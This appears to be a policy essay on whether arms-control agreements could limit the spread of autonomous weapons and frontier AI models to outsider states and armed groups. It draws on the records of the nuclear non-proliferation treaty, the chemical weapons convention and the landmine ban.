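# Keeping dangerous AI from rogue states and armed groups: what agreements can do when some ignore them

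## What could spread, to whom, and what agreements can do about it

Arms control means agreements by which states limit the weapons they research, produce, field or use. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 such agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. Governments, researchers and campaigners now ask whether similar agreements could restrain two different kinds of artificial intelligence. The first is weapons that pick their own targets. The second is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which might help users break into computer networks or design pathogens.

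Neither kind of agreement will bind everyone. Some states will refuse to sign, some will sign and cheat, and armed groups do not sign such treaties. An outsider is any state or armed group that has not joined an agreement or that breaks one it has joined.

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to actors that did not have it. An outright ban forbids everyone to develop, hold or use it. Partial containment aims only to delay the spread, make it more expensive or reduce the number of holders. Negotiators faced this choice in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category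 that needed intrusive inspection.

### What can spread

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone and the explosive have to be manufactured one unit at a time, but the targeting software can be copied at almost no cost. It is also invisible from outside. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, observes that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. An inspector who read the code would learn only what it did that day, since the owner could update it the next. An agreement could instead restrict features that inspectors can see. For example, states worried about swarms of small drones could prohibit all armed small drones, autonomous or not.

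A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his paper argues for preserving governments' ability to halt AI development. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because training scatters copies across many machines. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, since anyone can download its weights, run them and modify them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens such files to encryption rather than to centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

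*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers AI with "dangerous capabilities", which raise its potential for mass harm through means such as weapons development, cyber-offence and manipulation. It concludes that containment "becomes infeasible" once these capabilities spread. That seems right for a model file on the open internet, but it is too sweeping for capabilities that people can reach only through a company's servers.

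With hosted access, the company keeps the weights, and customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. Access is easy to buy. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese contributors, puts the price of using frontier models at several hundred dollars. But the company can monitor requests and close accounts, controls it lacks once a model has been downloaded. It can also admit only a limited set of users, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls structured access. Customers can still copy part of a model's capability without obtaining its weights through distillation, which means training another, usually weaker, model on its outputs.

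Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, comes from specialised chips, which are the hardest item to copy. A handful of factories make nearly all the best ones, and they rely on equally few suppliers of advanced memory and of the lithography machines that print the circuits. Each of these inputs is a chokepoint, meaning that few suppliers make it and it is hard to replace, so control over it restricts everyone downstream. Large clusters of chips are also visible because they draw power and need cooling, but their purpose is harder to see because, as Daley points out, the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

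Chips matter much more for training a model than for running one. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual AI chips), while a cluster of only a few can run it. Lamberth and Scharre later concluded in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a somewhat "leaky" restriction on chips could still work, because training requires a buyer to assemble so many of them. A few smuggled chips would not be enough to train a frontier model, but they may be enough for somebody who already has the weights to run one.

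Know-how is the least tangible of the five. It includes data, training methods and above all the tricks that reduce the compute a given capability requires. Barnett reports estimates of that reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at threefold, a job that takes 27,000 chips now would take 1,000 in three years. Ideas travel in published papers and in people's heads, and are hard to detect at a border, but the number of researchers who can advance the frontier is still fairly small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also points out that algorithmic secrets may be behind the frontier by the time a state steals them, and that the state could guard them against further spread.

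### Who might receive it

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as governments to which the West should deny AI inputs. Commentators often call some such governments "rogue states", and Lamberth and Scharre write of "pariah states". These are political labels for governments that others regard as defying international rules, and they are contested, partly because the speaker decides whom they fit. By contrast, one can check treaty by treaty whether a government is an "outsider". The United States, for example, is an outsider to the convention on cluster munitions.

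The four governments on that list also differ a good deal as recipients. A hostile government with its own industry can train models itself and steal what it cannot build. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Controls can slow such a government but probably can't do much more. However, it has cities, trade and armed forces to lose, so threats and bargains can influence it.

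A poor or sanctioned government has to buy, smuggle or download what it needs for AI. Chip controls greatly reduce its chances of training a frontier model but barely affect its ability to run an open-weight one. They can also burden poor governments that threaten nobody. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that the Global South could become more dependent on infrastructure that others own, and Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, worries about higher barriers for late-developing economies.

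The remaining recipients are non-state actors, such as armed groups, terrorist organisations, criminal gangs and individuals. An organised armed group may have money, territory and members with technical training. It can buy and adapt commercial drones, and it could run a downloaded model on modest hardware. Treaties do not bind it directly, but they can bind the governments whose territory its supplies pass through. Zheng Lefeng, also in the Brookings collection, argues that nuclear rules constrained terrorists indirectly in this way, because controls on materials made nuclear weapons harder to acquire and governments took responsibility for policing companies and individuals within their jurisdictions. Zheng doubts that this transfers well to AI, which is cheap and commercial, unlike nuclear technology.

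A small cell will not train a frontier model. It lacks expertise, and Chan worries most that a model could supply it by guiding non-experts step by step through obtaining materials and making a biological agent. Chip controls do little to reduce this danger. It depends largely on whether hosted models refuse to help and whether an equally capable open-weight model is available.

### The instruments

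States have several kinds of rule to choose from, and each acts at a different point in the life of a weapon.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on possession | Developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon | The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines |
| Limit on numbers | How many a state may have in peacetime | New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms, which expired in February 2026 |
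| Rule of use | What forces may do with the weapon in war | The old rule that a submarine must surface and give warning before it sinks a merchant ship |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Access to the technology behind the weapon | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Export control | Sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons without a licence | The US controls of October 2022 on AI chips for China |
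| Informal understanding | Whatever the parties agree to, without legal force | The 2024 consensus between the US and Chinese presidents that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |

Export controls are national laws, so one government can impose them without the target's consent, though it usually needs other suppliers to cooperate for them to work.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter less than one might expect. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while Lamberth and Scharre think the Missile Technology Control Regime, which has no legal force, has had some success in limiting missile exports. States sometimes show restraint without any agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they held back from deploying neutron bombs during the Cold War.

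Verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement, is also rarer than people often assume. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements that Wan and colleagues studied have no oversight, and states made no new agreement with independent inspection in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues treat this as a weakness that states chose. It matters less than it might seem, since states sometimes rely on their own intelligence services, as the superpowers did for the strategic arms limitation agreements of the 1970s. But those services must be able to observe what an agreement limits, and targeting software, unlike missile silos, can't be inspected by satellite.

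### What makes restraint likely

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control since ancient times and sorted the reasons for success or failure into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting the political order. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers keep them because nothing else does the same job.

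Desirability also depends on reciprocity, since a state holds back largely because it expects its enemy to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre's best evidence is James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

To be feasible, an agreement needs a clear rule. Soldiers on both sides can understand "no gas", but "no AI" would be too broad to use, as "no industrialisation" would have been in the nineteenth century. States must also be able to comply even when things go wrong. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint both had shown over bombing cities collapsed. Rivals must be able to check each other's compliance. Agreements that need fewer states have a better chance, which helps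 to explain why two hostile superpowers managed to conclude so many.

Military AI in general does badly on these tests because it is useful, hard to define, hard for inspectors to see, and available to a great many actors. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all of it is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. Frontier training looks more promising in one respect, because few states have the chips, but those states value the result highly, which probably makes them less willing to accept limits.

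The framework has a gap on armed groups because it is based on the behaviour of states. Reciprocity does little to restrain a cell that has no cities or army to retaliate against. For such groups, the useful measures are mostly those that restrict supply.

### The objection and two yardsticks

The simplest argument against such agreements is that they restrain only those who obey them, which gives everyone else an advantage. Dodge and Hochberg apply this to China. They argue that Americans would more or less obey an AI treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. The argument is strongest against mutual limits between rivals, where the side that complies gives up something it wanted. It is much weaker against a refusal to sell. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls, so they reject treaties but not partial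 containment.

How much the objection proves depends on how one judges a rule. One test is whether everyone complied, which is easy to apply and has some merit. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth cite, doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not. The other test is what would have happened without the rule. Scharre and Lamberth come closer to this one. They count arms control as successful when it restrains what states do. They note that very few agreements have had no violations, and they hold that a partly successful agreement can still reduce harm.

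The two yardsticks can lead to different verdicts on the same treaty. The convention on cluster munitions has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons openly. It fails the test of universal compliance, but Wan and colleagues credit it with imposing "real reputational costs" on users. That would count in its favour on the second yardstick, although they do not measure those costs. The number of signatories is also weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because a state that never wanted cluster munitions changed nothing by renouncing them.

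So the second yardstick is not always the more lenient one, and it is much harder to use, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. The evidence has to be indirect, such as what governments were planning beforehand, what smugglers charge, and how long a rival takes to catch up. The comparison should also include the rule's drawbacks, including whatever those who obeyed it gave up. A rule can even make things worse than they would have been. Lamberth and Scharre note that the American chip controls give companies a reason to redesign their manufacturing equipment without US technology so they can keep selling to China. If enough companies did so, the controls would weaken the chokepoint they depend on.

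## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states outside it

Some states have always remained outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty is old enough that researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened without it. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that the United States might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

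The gap between 25 and nine is encouraging, but it does not measure the treaty's effect. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb may also have decided against it for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

### An unequal bargain

States began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons by 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they open their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty bans nuclear weapons outright for these members but only partly contains them worldwide.

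According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of speeches at the treaty's review conferences, the disarmament promise reflected a common view in the 1960s that other states would not go without the bomb indefinitely while five kept theirs. The promise remains largely unfulfilled. Nuclear-armed states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Geo News. That is far below the Cold War peak of about 70,000, but none of the five is close to giving up its arsenal.

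Sharing civilian nuclear technology, as the treaty promises, can also help countries build weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes, and they take this as a warning about AI agreements that spread the technology they are meant to govern. In the clearest example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States.

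The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann cites a finding that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid are more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. He also argues that suppliers favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. Such countries tend to have dangerous neighbours, so some of them might have wanted a bomb even without aid. Still, aid surely made it easier for those that wanted a bomb to build one.

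### How inspectors account for the material

A bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A small laboratory can be enough to assemble the weapon, but making the material usually takes large plants or gives off detectable traces. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this is why monitoring has long concentrated on the material.

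A state begins by giving the agency a list of its nuclear material and the designs of its plants, and inspectors check that each plant matches its design. The operator divides the plant into zones and records everything that enters or leaves each one. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anybody has tampered with the stock. About once a year the operator measures everything on hand. Inspectors then count the items, weigh and scan some of them, and send small samples to a laboratory. Finally they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

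Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks in pipes. Inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than these causes would explain, and whether it approaches a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method works best at small plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error.

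*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that help make an agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, timely detection, and the response. Inspectors can provide the first two, but the response is up to governments. The agency's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

The accounts also cover only what a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret programme that they had mostly missed. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that agree to it.

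### What the outsiders did

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Israel built its weapons in secret and still does not confirm that it has them. India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and saw China test a bomb two years later. Pakistan stepped up its efforts to build a bomb after losing a war to India in 1971. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. The treaty therefore did not stop some of the governments that most wanted the bomb from getting it.

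Some states' refusal to join the treaty did not lead many others to leave it. France and China joined in 1992, and Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes, joined later in the decade. India's 1974 test also led the main nuclear exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened the rules on sales. In 2008 the group exempted India from some of those rules, which weakened the incentive to join the treaty by giving a country outside it much of what its members get.

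North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992. Inspectors' samples then suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended the withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

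*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, stresses that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is true, but North Korea made much of its progress toward a weapon while it was still a member. Inspections revealed the cheating early, and the freeze stopped plutonium production for about eight years, but other governments had no acceptable way to use that time.

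### The Khan network and the rules that followed

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that supplied a European uranium-enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. From the late 1980s he and a network of businessmen sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They bought or made parts in several countries, including at a Malaysian factory, and shipped many through Dubai.

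American and British intelligence services gradually penetrated the network. In October 2003 the German owner of a ship called the *BBC China* diverted it to an Italian port at their request, and searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with Washington and London. It renounced its programme that December and handed over documents that included a warhead design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

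The case shows how much damage one supplier outside a treaty can do, since Iran's first centrifuges followed Khan's design. But buying the equipment did not give Libya a bomb. Libya had ordered enough parts for 10,000 centrifuges, and most of what had arrived was still in crates when it gave up its weapons program. It had few engineers, and it still had to build the plant and run it long enough to make the material for a bomb.

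The treaty binds states, but much of Khan's network consisted of private businessmen. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and control their exports. The resolution also binds India, Pakistan and Israel, without requiring them to give up their own weapons. Its weakness is that it sets no penalty for a government that does little. Malaysia, for example, passed its main law on such exports only in 2010.

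The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to intercept suspect shipments. It is not a treaty, but more than 100 states have endorsed it and agreed to share intelligence and to search suspect ships and aircraft where existing law allows. American officials credited it with the *BBC China* seizure, though critics credit earlier intelligence work.

No armed group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, either before these measures or since, so the record can't show how much the measures helped. Fissile material is hard to get, which probably matters more, and the measures help keep it that way.

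### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Thirteen statistical studies have not settled whether the NPT reduces nuclear proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of them found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Very few states have built a bomb, and those that try usually keep the effort secret, so classifying two or three cases differently may change a study's result.

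A deeper problem, as with the convention on cluster munitions, is that governments choose whether to join. A government with no interest in the bomb gives up nothing by signing and gains technology. Another may want a bomb but sign under pressure from its allies, then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. In a third, new leaders may want a bomb but fear that leaving the treaty would expose their plans. The treaty restrains only governments that want a bomb, and they have every reason to pretend they don't, so it is hard to tell which members it restrains.

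Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that otherwise looked very similar. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. They also found that members were less likely to acquire the weapons.

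Matching can correct only for what researchers can measure, and a government's secret wish for the bomb is hard to measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this. They tested how strong a missing factor would have to be to reverse their result, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. This is only partly reassuring, because such a wish could easily be a large factor. It influences both whether a government joins the treaty and whether it starts a weapons programme.

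Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect, because the treaty may have restrained non-members too by reassuring them that their neighbours would not arm. The treaty probably did restrain some governments, but the sixfold figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

Security guarantees offer a different explanation. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, were allies protected by American nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It ratified the treaty in 1975 but kept trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, and cancelled the purchase only when Washington threatened the alliance. Taiwan, also a member of the treaty, continued secret work until American pressure ended it in 1988. In both cases American pressure seems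 to have mattered more than treaty membership. Guarantees do not explain every case, though. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s without a formal ally, and Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 despite having no such guarantee and bordering Israel.

When the threat of sanctions stops a nuclear weapons programme before it begins, nobody imposes any, so a list of actual sanctions leaves out the successes. Pakistan and North Korea, which built the bomb despite sanctions, are therefore a poor basis for judging whether sanctions work, because their governments had already decided to accept the consequences.

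These explanations can be right even if the treaty also mattered. Governments with little interest in the bomb will join on the treaty's terms alone, while those that are tempted may also need protection or threats. The treaty makes threats easier to carry out, because inspections supply evidence and a broken promise helps gather support for punishment. The treaty would probably have achieved much less without American power, but it also made American pressure easier to apply.

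### The treaty in 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the draft included a line that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language about Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The negotiators had also removed from the draft an expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a call for new US-Russian arms talks.

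The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong. The final document needs unanimity, so a dispute between two states can block it, and the treaty's obligations continue without it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. But the disagreements go beyond Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

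Iran is a more serious test of the treaty than the missing document. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, according to the Persian text of an agency report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure of a significant quantity.

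In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its declared nuclear material. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. According to Reuters, they had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

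None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

Iran's case shows a gap in the treaty, which let a member enrich uranium to nearly bomb grade under a civilian programme. Yet until the bombing began, inspectors knew roughly how much of this uranium Iran had. The attacks damaged the plants, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium and gave Iranian politicians grounds to argue that membership brings inspections without safety. Members of parliament have prepared bills to leave the treaty. The foreign ministry says the government has not decided to leave, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО,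 заявили в парламенте*.

### What AI shares with nuclear weapons and what it lacks

AI training depends on advanced chips, which governments can restrict much as exporting countries restricted sales of enrichment equipment. AI and nuclear technology also both have valuable civilian uses, so a government can develop either one legally and postpone a decision about weapons.

AI lacks a scarce material that nobody can copy. An inspector can detect the theft of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium because the owner has 25 kilograms less. Copying a model's weights leaves the owner's file in place, so the agency's equation would give a loss of zero. Dodge and Hochberg add that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory for an inspector to see. A thief who copies a model also gets the finished product, whereas Libya got crates of parts. Any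 AI treaty modeled on the nuclear one would therefore have to rely on counting chips rather than models, and on acting before the weights leak.

Nuclear inspectors also had time to learn from their failures, since the Additional Protocol came six years after the Gulf War. Allison and Herzog argue that detection methods tend to improve in bursts after a crisis, while commercial demand pushes AI forward continuously. They worry that AI could help governments design and hide nuclear programmes, partly by replacing the expert knowledge they have needed. In their illustrative model, concealment scores 20 and detection scores 50 today, and AI then raises the concealment score faster. The scores are assumptions, as they make clear, so the model can't predict when concealment might overtake detection. Even if it did, a government would still need uranium or plutonium.

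## The bans on chemical weapons and landmines

The conventions on chemical weapons and anti-personnel landmines forbid every member to hold or use these weapons, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five states keep nuclear weapons. Governments and armed groups have broken both bans many times. Syria's government began using chlorine as a weapon within a year of joining the chemical weapons convention.

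### How the chemical weapons ban works

Early rules against gas had large loopholes. In 1899 governments agreed not to fire it in projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that German troops were therefore technically within the rules when they released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas by any method but not its manufacture. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if another country broke it.

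The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, forbids members to develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds an amount that fits that use. A waterworks can legally hold chlorine to treat water, for example, but chlorine put in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that haven't been invented yet, though inspectors sometimes have to judge what an owner intends.

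Members declare their stockpiles, their former weapons factories and many of their civilian chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists. The first covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. A member may keep no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. The second and third lists consist largely of precursors, the ingredients of weapons. Industry uses the chemicals on the second list in modest amounts and those on the third in bulk. Inspectors watch members destroy their weapons and visit a selection of civilian plants to check that their work matches what was declared.

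The convention also restricts trade with non-members. Members may not sell them chemicals on the first two lists, with minor exceptions, and must obtain a written assurance of peaceful use before selling them anything on the third. A country with a chemical industry therefore loses trade by staying out, which probably helps explain why 193 states have joined. Egypt and North Korea have not, and Israel signed but never ratified.

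Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. No member has ever done so. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might face a similar demand in return.

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of this in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The convention deserves only part of the credit, because Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of the total and had already decided to get rid of most of it. Congress ordered the US Army to destroy its ageing stock in 1985, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their holdings to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention required both countries to destroy everything, with inspectors present, and it brought in other owners.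 India, which had promised jointly with Pakistan in 1992 never to acquire chemical weapons, declared about 1,000 tonnes in 1997 as a member of the convention.

### Syria and Islamic State

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of these left the country by ship in June 2014. But from 2014 Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in April 2017 an aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, killing more than 80 people. Joint investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the government responsible.

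Inspectors were much better at establishing what had happened than governments were at stopping it. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in November 2017. OPCW members then voted to let the organisation name culprits itself, and its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2021 members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights. America had responded more harshly with missile strikes in 2017, and again in 2018 alongside Britain and France. Chlorine attacks continued after the first strikes and largely stopped after the second, but by then the government was winning the war anyway.

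Syria violated the convention, but the outcome would probably have been worse without it. Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria in the summer of 2014, just as the last declared chemicals were leaving the country. If the full stockpile had remained, the group might have captured some of it, and the government could have kept using sarin on the scale of the Ghouta attack. Instead, the government relied mostly on chlorine, which is far less deadly. Syria joined the convention because of the threat of air strikes, but the convention supplied the inspectors, the procedures and a legal duty that Syria's ally Russia could publicly support.

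Islamic State never intended to obey the convention. It used chlorine in Iraq and Syria and made its own sulphur mustard, a blistering agent used in the First World War. The joint investigators confirmed that it had used mustard on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Although the group had plenty of money and controlled a large city with university laboratories, its chemical attacks killed few people compared with its bombs and guns. The programme declined as the group's enemies killed or captured its specialists and then retook its territory. The convention could not deter such a group, but it had reduced the ready-made stocks the group might have seized.

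### Why Aum Shinrikyo fell short

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had better conditions for making chemical weapons than almost any other non-state actor. It had thousands of members, great wealth, trained scientists and its own buildings in a peaceful country whose police largely left it alone. Its leader preached that an apocalyptic war was coming, and the sect planned to produce enough sarin to kill a city's population. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo underground. The attack injured thousands and killed 14, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. By comparison, bombers using ordinary explosives killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004.

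The sect had enough money and could make a little sarin in a laboratory, but its large plant never worked as planned. Its leader promoted people for loyalty, and secrecy kept them from consulting anyone with more expertise. The sect expected a police raid, so it attacked in a hurry with an impure batch and a crude method of release. Its attempts at biological weapons failed altogether, for similar reasons. Some researchers fear that an AI model could provide the kind of expert advice the sect lacked.

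The Aum case shows how a treaty like the chemical convention can strengthen domestic law, though it did not test the convention itself, which was not yet in force in 1995. After a sarin attack killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, police found chemical traces near the sect's compound, but no Japanese law prohibited making sarin. The convention requires each member to make this a crime for anyone on its territory. Japan passed the necessary laws within weeks of the Tokyo attack and ratified the convention that September. Police can now act on the preparations alone, and controls on precursors make large purchases easier to notice. A small batch would still be hard to detect, and a better-run group might do more harm with it than Aum did.

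### The landmine ban and its record

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, whether that person is a soldier or a child. In the mid-1990s, governments that wanted a ban could not get one through UN talks, which required consensus. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to negotiate separately, an approach that some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want to copy. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

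Members of the Ottawa Convention may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The convention has no inspectors, so governments report on themselves, and a coalition of campaign groups checks what it can from public information. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearing charity MAG, reports that 163 square kilometres of land and 115,000 mines were cleared in 2025.

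More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed 12 producers, all outside the convention. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines, and the other eight were listed because they had not promised to stop. Open trade between states had almost ended by the late 1990s. The main recent exception is the United States, which announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024, though Iran has also advertised mines for export.

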